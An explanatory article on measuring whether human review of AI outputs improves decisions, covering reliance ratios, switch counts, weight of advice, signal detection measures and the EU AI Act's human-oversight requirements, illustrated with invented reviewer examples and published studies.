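# Measuring whether human review of AI outputs changes decisions for the better

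## What it means for human review to change an outcome

In human review of AI outputs, a person looks at an AI system's output and decides whether to accept, change or reject it. Doctors do this with software that reads scans, loan officers with credit scores, and programmers with generated code. Laws and company policies often require review as a safeguard, on the assumption that a person will catch some of the system's mistakes. Researchers can test that assumption by scoring people's decisions against a correct answer.

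A physician might examine a scan alongside an AI system's report of no cancer, agree with it, and send the patient home. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which the physician would have diagnosed the cancer without the AI but misses it because of the AI's wrong advice. The patient's file would show that a qualified person looked at the output and signed, but not that the AI's advice had changed the diagnosis.

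Judging whether the check helped requires four facts: what the physician would have concluded alone (the initial answer), what the AI reported, what the physician decided after seeing the report (the final answer), and whether the patient had cancer (the reference answer, which researchers treat as correct when they score decisions). One patient still provides very little evidence, because a physician who accepts every AI report will seem to have good judgment whenever the AI is right. A useful test therefore needs many cases, including a fair number in which the AI is wrong.

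### Before and after what?

Suppose a reviewer works through 100 cases. The reviewer alone gets 70 right, the AI alone gets 85 right, and the reviewer gets 80 right after seeing the AI's answers. These figures are invented but plausible.

The reviewer's score rises from 70 before seeing the AI's output to 80 after, so the AI helped the reviewer. The AI's output, however, scored 85 before the reviewer corrected it and 80 afterward, so the reviewer made it worse. Both comparisons are accurate and involve the same person and cases, but only the second measures what the review contributed.

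The number of right answers fell from 85 to 80 because the reviewer corrected 4 of the AI's 15 wrong answers, a catch rate of 27%, but replaced 9 of its 85 right answers with wrong ones. An organisation that counted only catches would record four successes and conclude that its review process was working well. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's skill at working with AI, requires any test of how well someone catches AI errors to also measure how well that person leaves correct output alone.

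An organisation can also compare its results before and after it adopts an AI system, or before and after it adds human review to a system it already runs. A hospital might count missed cancers in the year before and the year after. This measure is closer to what patients care about, and it reflects things that scoring answers leaves out, such as how long the review takes and whether anyone acts on the decision. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain from the AI's output to the human decision, the action and the final outcome, and finds limited evidence that AI significantly improves the final outcome. A better diagnosis, for example, does not help a patient who never gets the treatment. However, staff, patients and procedures also change from one year to the next, and any of these changes could have affected the result.

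### Better than which alternative?

The invented reviewer's accuracy with AI assistance (80%) is higher than the person's alone (70%) but lower than the AI's alone (85%), so whether it counts as a success depends on the comparison. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. The example does not meet this definition, although a paper could truthfully report that AI assistance raised accuracy by ten percentage points.

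A stricter standard compares the final decisions with the best possible combination of the reviewer's and the AI's answers. Applying it requires knowing how their errors overlap. Suppose that, of 100 cases, the reviewer's initial answer and the AI's answer were both right in 63 and both wrong in 8, while only the reviewer was right in 7 and only the AI in 22. Someone who always sided with whichever was right would score 63 + 7 + 22 = 92. The actual score was 80, so 12 cases were decided wrongly even though either the reviewer or the AI had the right answer.

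Whether 92 is a fair target depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern a person could spot, from systematic errors, which do. If all the errors are random, the reviewer can't tell which outputs to reject, and the best policy is to follow whichever party is more accurate on average. In the example, that means accepting everything the AI produces and scoring 85. Schemmer and colleagues cite earlier work on automation in which always relying on the machine is appropriate because it is 99% reliable and the person is right half the time. If instead the AI tends to fail on, say, blurred scans, a reviewer who has noticed this can beat both the AI and their own unaided score. The highest realistic score is therefore somewhere between 85 and 92, and it is hard to say where without studying the errors.

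The right comparison depends mostly on what would happen otherwise. A hospital that already employs radiologists and is considering buying an AI system should compare the radiologists using the AI with the radiologists alone. An agency that already runs an AI system and is considering hiring people to check it should compare the checked output with the unchecked output. On the invented figures, hiring them would reduce accuracy. There may still be good reasons to keep a person involved, such as having someone who can answer for the decision, but those reasons need their own justification because a gain over the person alone doesn't support them.

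### The eight patterns

Each case has an initial answer, an AI answer and a final answer, each either right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns. The last column shows how many of the 100 invented cases fit each pattern.

| Initial answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The reviewer was right and the AI's answer confirmed it | 62 |
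| Right | Right | Wrong | The reviewer dropped a right answer that the AI's answer supported | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reviewer held on to a right answer against wrong advice | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The reviewer gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The reviewer dropped a mistake and took the AI's right answer | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The reviewer kept a mistake despite right advice | 8 |
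| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The reviewer found the right answer without help from the AI's answer | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The reviewer was wrong and the AI's answer did nothing to correct it | 7 |

The physician who missed the cancer because of the AI's advice belongs in the row right, wrong, wrong. A physician who would have missed it anyway belongs in the bottom row. The outcome for the patient is the same, but the remedy is different. The second physician lacked the skill to find the cancer, so a warning about the AI's weaknesses might not have been enough. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference also matters ethically, because the AI convinced the first physician of something false, while the second could not have solved the case alone.

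The literature has no settled names for these rows. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes. The oldest ignores the reviewer's initial answer and counts any acceptance of a wrong AI answer as over-reliance and any rejection of a right one as under-reliance, which is how the terms are used here. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), an experimental paper on how people rely on biased AI, uses a narrower definition, in which over-reliance happens only when the reviewer switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. With the invented figures, the broad definition gives 11 cases of over-reliance and the narrow one gives 4, so two studies could report very different rates even if their participants behaved identically.

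*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) develops a scheme for medical decisions that covers all eight rows and links them to psychological biases. In the version that Campagner and colleagues use, giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one is linked to automation bias, and keeping a wrong answer despite right advice is linked to "self-anchoring". Some labels are awkward, such as "beneficial over-reliance", which sounds like a fault but describes a reviewer who replaces a mistake with the AI's right answer. It seems wise to treat the biases as hypotheses, because a row records three answers but not the reasoning behind them. A reviewer who rejected wrong advice after careful checking lands in the same row as one who never listens to the AI.

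In four of the rows, the reviewer and the AI start out both right or both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues leave these rows out of their measure of reliance because the answers don't show what the reviewer relied on. If the physician thought "no cancer", the AI reported "no cancer" and the physician then decided "no cancer", the physician could have been relying on the AI or on their own reading. Leaving these rows out is sensible when studying how advice changes minds, but it would be a mistake when studying review as a safeguard, because 7 of the 11 wrong outputs that got past the reviewer are in the bottom row, where the reviewer and the AI both started out wrong.

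The table treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Also, when a question has more than two possible answers, the reviewer and the AI can be wrong in different ways, and the bottom row doesn't show whether one wrong answer was changed to another.

### Recording the first answer

Filling in the table requires a sequential design, in which the reviewer answers first, then sees the AI output and may revise. In a concurrent design, the reviewer sees the case and the AI output together and answers once. Researchers can still score those answers and compare them with the answers of the AI alone and of people working without AI. They cannot observe a switch, meaning a change from the initial answer to the AI's answer, because there is no initial answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design and 4 a concurrent one, with some using both.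 However, much real work is concurrent, with the AI's draft already on the screen when the reviewer opens the file, and asking people to commit to an answer first may change how they treat the advice.

The sequential design comes from psychology and predates the current interest in AI. In *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced what researchers now call the judge-advisor system. A "judge" is responsible for the decision, and an "advisor" offers an opinion that the judge may use or ignore. The judge usually forms an opinion before receiving the advice, so that the experimenter can see how much the advice changed it.

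In an experiment from *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of fifteen historical events. They then saw each of their estimates next to one from another student, which a computer had picked at random, and gave a final estimate. More accurate final estimates earned a small bonus. In the sample question, about the opening of the Suez Canal (1869), the student's first estimate is 1905 and the advisor's is 1830. On average, participants moved 27% of the way towards the advice, which here would mean a final estimate of about 1885. Twenty-eight of the thirty gave more weight on average to their own opinion than to the advisor's. Across the paper's studies, using advice made judgments significantly more accurate, though less so than the best use of it would have.

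So people in these studies typically gave advice too little weight. That is weak evidence about AI, because the advisors were fellow students with no special knowledge of history, and a reviewer may have much better grounds for deferring to a system with a strong record. Medical researchers used the same method in the 1990s to test programs such as ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference, which suggested diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and test results. Doctors listed the diagnoses they thought likely, consulted the program, and then made their list again.

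### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses such as remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what it can and cannot do, to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation, and to stop the system.

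For remote biometric identification, the article also prohibits acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 14 also names automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar definition and adds that people with this tendency discount information that contradicts the machine. The report notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, automation bias has led people to follow wrong advice from older automated systems and to overlook problems that those systems failed to flag. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to account for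 their decisions.

The article requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a much weaker condition than performing well. The reviewer in the invented example could know all about automation bias, have full authority to override the AI, and still let 11 of its 15 wrong answers through. The article sets no minimum catch rate and prescribes no test. But it does require oversight to be effective and states its purpose, and it is hard to see how a provider could show that oversight is effective or serves that purpose without measuring what reviewers do when the AI is wrong.

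Providers have some time to work this out. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Article 14, partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will fall under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

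## Counting switches between first and final answers

When a study records a reviewer's initial answer, the AI's answer and the reviewer's final answer for every case, researchers usually summarize them in a few ratios. Each ratio leaves out some information, so the choice of ratio can change how a reviewer is judged.

A second invented example has 200 yes/no questions and two reviewers, A and B, who give the same initial answers. Both the reviewers and the AI are right in 100 cases and wrong in 20. Only the reviewers are right in another 20, and only the AI is right in the remaining 60. The reviewers therefore start at 60% accuracy, and the AI scores 80%. Because each question has only two possible answers, the reviewers and the AI agree whenever they are both wrong, so they disagree only in the 80 cases where one is right and the other is wrong.

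Neither reviewer changes an answer when the AI agrees with it. When only the AI is right, Reviewer A switches in 30 of the 60 cases and Reviewer B in 35. When only the reviewer is right, A switches in 10 of the 20 cases and B in 5. Both switch 40 times, but A finishes with 140 right answers (70%) and B with 150 (75%).

### Five ratios

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which the reviewer switched, among those where the reviewer and the AI initially disagreed. Both are easy to calculate because they don't require the reference answer, but for the same reason researchers can't use either to tell a good switch from a bad one.

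The other three ratios use the reference answer. Accuracy under initial disagreement, which papers often shorten to "accuracy-wid", is the share of disagreements that end in a right final answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong initial answer and right AI advice in which the reviewer corrected the error. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right initial answer and wrong AI advice in which the reviewer kept the initial answer. Schemmer and colleagues proposed these last two as a pair.

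| Measure | Formula | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 160/200 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Switch fraction | switches ÷ initial disagreements | 40/80 = 50% | 40/80 = 50% |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | right final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 40/80 = 50% | 50/80 = 62.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | corrected errors ÷ correctable errors | 30/60 = 50% | 35/60 = 58% |
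| Relative self-reliance | right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ right initial answers that met wrong advice | 10/20 = 50% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Final accuracy | right final answers ÷ all cases | 140/200 = 70% | 150/200 = 75% |

The first two rows are the same for A and B, so a manager who tracked only agreement and switching would see no difference between them. A's results match the average result of tossing a coin at each disagreement. A still gains ten percentage points over working alone, because the AI is right in 60 of the 80 disagreements.

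He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, calculated all five ratios for 249 people answering four-option logic questions. If a person's first answer and the AI's answer are different but both wrong, their formulas count the case as a disagreement in the switch fraction and in accuracy under initial disagreement. They exclude it from relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which require one of the two answers to be right.

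Two tasks can have similar agreement fractions but very different switch fractions. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 260 people to make 50 yes/no predictions each about one of three things: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI models that were each right 70% of the time, and answered again. With a single AI, the agreement fraction was 86% for income and 80% for reoffending, but the switch fraction was 54% for income and 33% for reoffending. Most of the agreement came from cases where the participant's first answer already matched the AI's.

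In the reoffending task, the agreement fraction rose from 80% with one AI to 85% with five. Tsuchiya and Baba decline to interpret the rise as greater reliance because none of the other four ratios changed significantly. With several AIs, they compared each final answer with the majority's, so agreement may have risen only because a majority of five matched participants' own views more often. Campagner and colleagues also argue that agreement and switch rates are not enough. In their four medical studies, which cover 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely.

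The two relative measures can also show whether the reviewer improved on the AI. Schemmer and colleagues reason that a reviewer adds to the AI's score by keeping right answers against wrong advice, and subtracts from it by rejecting right advice. The reviewer beats the AI if

relative self-reliance × (cases where only the reviewer was right) > (1 − relative AI reliance) × (cases where only the AI was right).

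For Reviewer B, the left side is 0.75 × 20 = 15 and the right side is 25, so B finishes 10 correct answers short of the AI's 160. Even a reviewer who never gave up a right answer would have to correct more than two thirds of the 60 correctable errors to beat this AI. The inequality assumes, as in the example, that nothing changes in cases where the reviewer and the AI initially agree. It tests only whether the reviewer's final answers beat the AI's. Complementarity also requires them to beat the reviewer's unaided score, which A's and B's both do easily.

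### Estimates and probabilities

Counting switches doesn't work when the answer is a number, because a reviewer can move part of the way towards the AI's estimate. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |AI's estimate − initial estimate|

A value of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and 1 usually means the reviewer adopted it completely. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review swaps the numerator and denominator of this fraction. Yaniv's participants moved an average of 27% of the way towards the advice, which is a weight of 0.27.

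Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice is calculated without the true answer. In the Suez Canal question (first estimate 1905, advice 1830, true date 1869), a weight of 0.27 cuts the student's error from 36 years to 16. Splitting the difference would have cut it to less than two years, while adopting the advice would have raised it to 39. The ideal weight was therefore about 0.48, but nobody could have known that without knowing the answer. The formula is also undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and because it uses absolute differences, a reviewer who moves 20 years away from the advice gets the same score as one who moves 20 years towards it.

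For probabilities, the distance moved is misleading in another way. Going from 50% to 60% is a mild change of mind, while going from 89% to 99% means the reviewer now allows a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong instead of 11 in 100. The change in log-odds accounts for this. The odds of a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and

change in log-odds = ln(final odds) − ln(initial odds).

By this measure the first change is 0.41 and the second is 2.5.

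This scale also gives a benchmark for how far a reviewer should move, since under Bayes' rule a piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, both when the true answer is yes and when it is no. A "yes" from that AI is four times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no, so it should add ln 4, or about 1.39, to the reviewer's log-odds. A reviewer who starts at 60% and hears "yes" should go to about 86%, provided the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's own. A reviewer who stops at 80% has moved by 0.98, or 71% of the ideal amount. The measure fails if someone answers 0% or 100%, because the log-odds are then infinite, and researchers have to cap such answers at an arbitrary value such as 1% or 99%.

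### When the reviewer already agrees

The two relative measures exclude the 120 of 200 cases in which A and B agree with the AI from the start. Half of the AI's 40 mistakes are in this group, so B's relative self-reliance of 75% overstates how reliably B catches mistakes. B catches 15 of the 40, or 37.5%, and A catches 10, or 25%.

Counting switches may also miss some of the AI's influence when its answer matches the reviewer's first answer. A reviewer leaning towards "yes" might stop looking for reasons to doubt it after seeing the AI's "yes". Asking for confidence or a probability with each answer reveals some of this influence. Campagner and colleagues include changes in confidence in their definition of influence, and Tsuchiya and Baba found that confidence rose after the advice in most of their conditions. But a confidence rating can't show whether the reviewer would have found a mistake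 without seeing the AI's answer.

### Different reviewers, different denominators

The ratios for A and B are comparable only because the two gave the same initial answers. Reviewer C is more skilled, and C's initial answers are right 80% of the time, the same as the AI's. C and the AI are both right in 130 cases and both wrong in 10. In 30 cases only the AI is right, and C switches to the right answer in 15 of them. In the other 30 only C is right at first, and C gives up the right answer in 9 of them.

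| Measure | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | 62.5% | 60% |
| Relative AI reliance | 58% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 70% |
| Initial accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 83% |

C scores lower than B on all three ratios but gets more final answers right and is the only one of the three reviewers to achieve complementarity. An agency that ranked its staff by relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance would place B above C, its best reviewer.

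B did gain more from the AI, so the ratios aren't exactly wrong. But each ratio covers only the cases where the reviewer disagreed with the AI, and a better reviewer disagrees on different cases. C's remaining errors are probably also harder than B's, since C already got the easy cases right, and a reviewer who finds a case hard may find it equally hard to recognize that the AI's answer is right. A fair comparison between reviewers would need cases of similar difficulty in each denominator, or at least the raw counts next to the percentages.

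### Small counts

Relative self-reliance for A and B is calculated from only 20 of the 200 test cases. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70% for A's 50%, and from about 53% to 89% for B's 75%. These intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Published experiments often have much less data. In a study by He and colleagues, participants answered questions in batches of six, with wrong advice on two. One person's relative self-reliance in a batch can therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and it is undefined if the person's initial answers to both of those questions were wrong. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, the average scores imply that each participant disagreed with a single AI in roughly 15 of 50 cases, and gave a right first answer and then got wrong advice in only about six. Keeping or giving up one more of those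 right answers would change the person's relative self-reliance by 17 percentage points.

Researchers then have to decide how to combine reviewers' scores. If one reviewer corrects 1 error out of 1 and another corrects 5 out of 20, the average of their two scores is 62.5%, but together they corrected 6 out of 21, or 29%. Dropping reviewers who have no score can also bias the result, because a reviewer with no correctable errors may be one of the best.

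The uncertainty remains large even in group results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that included examples with explanations that only showed which features influenced the AI's output. Relative AI reliance was higher with examples, but the 99% confidence interval for the increase ran from 0.3% to 32.9%, so the effect could be almost zero or very large.

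Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of them. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance went from 72% to 69%, which was not a significant change. They conclude that participants weren't simply following the AI more often, since that would also have reduced relative self-reliance significantly. This conclusion seems too strong, because the reported test statistic is compatible with a fall of about ten points in relative self-reliance, which is as large as the rise in relative AI reliance.

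### What class imbalance does to the scores

With more cases, the ratios would be steadier but would still depend on which mistakes the AI makes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested this by changing the pattern of errors while holding the AI's accuracy fixed. Forty-six adults in the UK, recruited online, diagnosed fictitious patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue fever from ten symptoms. They worked with two AI models in random order. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained mostly on dengue cases (known as class imbalance), so it diagnosed dengue too often. Participants saw 60 cases with each model, and each model was right in 30 of them.

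| Average score | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 55% | 12% |
| Relative self-reliance | 58% | 75% |

The same people worked with two AI models that had the same visible accuracy. With the balanced model, they corrected 55% of their correctable errors and gave up 42% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. With the unbalanced model, they corrected only 12% of their correctable errors and gave up 25% of those right answers. Someone who looked only at relative self-reliance, the share of right answers kept despite wrong advice, would therefore think the unbalanced model had made them better reviewers.

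The paper's explanation is that people noticed the skew and stopped listening to the model even when it was right. The 12% may also partly reflect sensible reasoning about an artificial set of patients. The instructions described dengue as "very rare" and mentioned only six locally acquired cases in Europe, but the cases shown with the unbalanced model included a disproportionate number of dengue patients. A participant who took the instructions seriously had good reason to reject a dengue diagnosis, and the scoring counts this as under-reliance whenever the diagnosis was right.

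In an exploratory analysis, the study also found that participants working with the unbalanced model became more likely to diagnose dengue as the trials went on, even before they saw the advice for each case. Those working with the balanced model became less likely to do so. If reviewers gradually pick up an AI's tendencies, their initial answers no longer show how they would have decided without it. Those answers also differ from the AI's advice less often, so the relative measures miss more of the AI's influence as that influence grows.

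### Three classifications of the same eight patterns

Researchers disagree about which of the eight patterns of right and wrong answers should count as reliance. Raees and Papangelis selected their 22 experiments from 729 search results. They classed ten under what they call the traditional view, ten under the "appropriateness" view that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, and two under the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues. Thirteen of the 22 reported some measure of over-reliance, ten reported relative AI reliance, and nine reported relative self-reliance.

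The views differ most clearly when the initial answer, the AI's answer and the final answer are all wrong, as in 20 of the cases that A and B reviewed. Under the traditional view, this is over-reliance, because the reviewer accepted a wrong AI output. It is unclassified under the appropriateness view and "detrimental reliance" under the dominance view.

The traditional view doesn't need an initial answer, so it also works for concurrent designs and for systems already in use. It also suits the study of review as a safeguard, because it counts every wrong output that gets through. Its weakness is that it gives the reviewer credit for agreeing with the AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that scores reliance this way. Natural-language explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants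 overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues want to isolate that ability, so they count only the four patterns in which either the reviewer or the AI, but not both, was initially right. This makes theirs the cleanest measure of how people handle conflicting advice. They leave out the other patterns partly because it is hard to tell whom a reviewer relied on when both gave the same answer. They also regard a right answer that the reviewer finds after both were wrong as a product of collaboration, and doubt that "reliance" describes it.

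Cabitza and colleagues divide technology's influence on human judgment into a harmful part, automation bias, and a beneficial part, "algorithm appreciation", and illustrate their methods with four medical case studies. Their approach has the advantage of keeping all eight patterns and labeling each by whether the result was good or bad. Campagner and colleagues build on this by comparing the odds of a bad pattern with the odds of its good counterpart. For self-anchoring, they compare mistakes that the reviewer kept despite right advice with mistakes that the reviewer corrected. Reviewer A, with 30 of each, scores 1, and B scores 0.67. In their study of MRI scans the figure was 6.94, so doctors kept their mistakes far more often than they took the AI's right answer. A drawback of the approach is that a label such as "detrimental reliance" suggests that relying on the AI caused the mistake,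 even when the reviewer was wrong from the start.

The choice of denominator widens the gap between the broad and narrow definitions of over-reliance. Reviewer A's rate is 75% on the broad definition (30 of the AI's 40 wrong answers) and 50% on the narrow one (10 of 20 possible cases). The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review uses the narrow definition but divides by all 80 initial disagreements, which gives Reviewer A a rate of 12.5%.

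None of these schemes is easy to apply to AI-written text. Raees and Papangelis note that most of the measures come from classification tasks, where there is a fixed right answer and the reviewer either accepts or rejects the AI's answer. When a lawyer keeps two paragraphs of an AI-drafted contract and rewrites the third, the result can't be counted as either switching or refusing to switch.

For yes/no questions, researchers don't have to agree on the best measure before they publish. They can report the number of cases in each of the eight patterns, ideally for each reviewer, and readers can calculate any of the yes/no measures from those counts.

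## Telling better judgment from deference to the AI

Reviewer A gained ten percentage points in accuracy without showing discernment, which means switching to the AI's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Random switching towards the AI tends to raise accuracy when the AI is right more often than the reviewer, so a gain in accuracy is not evidence of discernment.

### Splitting the gain in two

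For yes/no questions, some simple algebra separates the gain that blind switching would produce from the rest. Let N be the number of cases, n1 the number that only the AI got right, and n2 the number that only the reviewer got right at first. The reviewer switches in a share a of the n1 cases and a share b of the n2 cases. (So a is relative AI reliance, and b is one minus relative self-reliance.) Each switch in the n1 cases adds a right answer and each switch in the n2 cases removes one, which gives

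total gain = (a·n1 − b·n2) ÷ N.

The overall switch rate under disagreement is

s = (a·n1 + b·n2) ÷ (n1 + n2).

Now imagine someone who switches just as often but pays no attention to whether the AI is right. For this person a and b both equal s, so

gain from deference = s(n1 − n2) ÷ N.

Subtract this from the total gain, put everything over the denominator (n1 + n2)N, and the terms in n1² and n2² cancel. What remains is

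gain from discernment = 2(a − b)·n1·n2 ÷ ((n1 + n2)·N).

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right (n1) | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Only the reviewer right (n2) | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Switch rate when the AI is right (a) | 50% | 58% | 50% |
| Switch rate when the AI is wrong (b) | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| Overall switch rate (s) | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Gain from deference | 10 points | 10 points | 0 points |
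| Gain from discernment | 0 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Final accuracy | 70% | 75% | 83% |

Deference accounts for all of A's gain and for 10 of B's 15 points. B's other 5 points come from discernment, but B's accuracy of 75% is still below the AI's 80%, so B would have scored higher by accepting every AI output. C gained the least, but all of that gain is discernment, because C and the AI are equally accurate and blind switching would have gained C nothing.

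If the AI were weaker, with 20 cases that only the AI got right (n1) and 60 that only the reviewer got right (n2), a reviewer who switched blindly half the time would lose ten points. Discernment also adds little when the same party is nearly always right in disagreements. If only the AI were right in 78 cases and only the reviewer in 2, discernment at B's switch rates would add less than one point.

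"Deference" here describes a pattern in the answers, not a state of mind. A reviewer who thought hard about every disagreement and still couldn't tell who was right would get the same score as one who tossed a coin. The estimates are also rough with only 200 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for B's five points runs from about 1.6 to 8.4.

The formulas assume that the reviewer keeps their answer when the AI agrees with it. They hold only for yes/no questions, because with more options a reviewer can switch from one wrong answer to another without changing accuracy.

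Comparing a with b is still informative in those tasks. With the unbalanced model in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a was 12% and b was 25%, which is worse than blind switching. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, a was 30% and b was 28% when no words were highlighted, so participants showed almost no discernment.

### When nobody recorded a first answer

In a concurrent design there are no switches to count, but a similar comparison is possible. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what happens when people follow an AI without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the AI's accuracy is p and the person follows it in a share f of cases, a yes/no decision is right when the person follows a right answer or rejects a wrong one:

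expected accuracy = p·f + (1 − p)(1 − f).

Suppose a person choosing between two options follows the AI 70% of the time, whether or not it is right. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the person's expected accuracy is 58%. Expected accuracy rises linearly with f, the rate at which the person follows the AI, with a slope of 2p − 1, where p is the AI's accuracy. Any interface change that makes people follow a fairly good AI more often will therefore look like an improvement.

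The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* closely fits this description. Its 240 participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the cars. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, each with a written explanation. Participants' accuracy was 61.8% when they saw only the overall verdict and 66.9% with the fullest display.

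People with the fullest display followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%), but they also rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Overall, they followed the AI in 74.1% of cases instead of 64.9%. With an AI that is 75% accurate, following it that much more often, regardless of whether it was right, would add 4.6 points to their accuracy, nearly all of the 5.1-point difference. Participants also followed the AI more when they could see that its two partial verdicts agreed, although the experimenters had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed.

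Some people do slightly worse than if they had chosen at random when to follow the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) that compared static with interactive explanations of an AI that was right 67.4% of the time. Participants followed the AI in 85.9% and 87.9% of cases and were right in 61.5% and 60.7%. If they had followed it equally often but picked those cases at random, they would have been right in about 62.5% and 63.2%.

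A reviewer who accepts almost all of an AI's answers can also outperform it by luck. Suppose an AI gets 60 of 100 cases right and a reviewer rejects five of its answers at random. The reviewer beats the AI if at least three of the five are wrong, and Schoeffer and colleagues put the chance at 31%. If participants in a study accepted almost everything, complementarity by a small margin is weak evidence that they had any skill.

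Reviewer A illustrates a drawback of this method. A's final answers match the AI's in 80% of cases and the AI is right in 80%, so blindly following the AI at that rate would give an expected accuracy of 68%. A scores 70%, despite having no discernment. The extra two points come from A's initial answers, which differ from the AI's more often when the AI is wrong. A's independent knowledge of the task is useful to an organisation that wants errors caught, but a concurrent design can't separate it from skill at judging advice.

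### Sensitivity and willingness to switch

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, also separates discernment from a general readiness to accept advice. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to oversight, treating the overseer's task as detecting inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses that account to analyse switching. A switch is a "hit" when the AI is right and a "false alarm" when the AI is wrong, so the hit rate is a and the false alarm rate is b.

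The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the reviewer an impression of how credible it is. Right advice tends to seem more credible than wrong advice, but the two overlap, and the reviewer switches whenever the impression passes some threshold. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(a) − z(b)

criterion: c = −½[z(a) + z(b)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves. The criterion is the position of the threshold, and a positive value means that the reviewer is reluctant to switch.

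Reviewer A has a sensitivity of 0 and a criterion of 0. For Reviewer B, z(58%) is 0.21 and z(25%) is −0.67, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.88 and a criterion of 0.23. Unlike the gain from discernment, sensitivity doesn't depend on how often the AI is right when it and the reviewer disagree, so it is better for comparing people who worked with different AIs. However, sensitivity doesn't show how much the reviewer's skill improved accuracy.

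Small counts are a problem here too. The 95% confidence interval for B's sensitivity runs from about 0.2 to 1.6. A reviewer who resists wrong advice in all six cases has a false alarm rate of 0, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half a case to the count and one to the total, which turns 0 out of 6 into 0.5 out of 7, or 7%.

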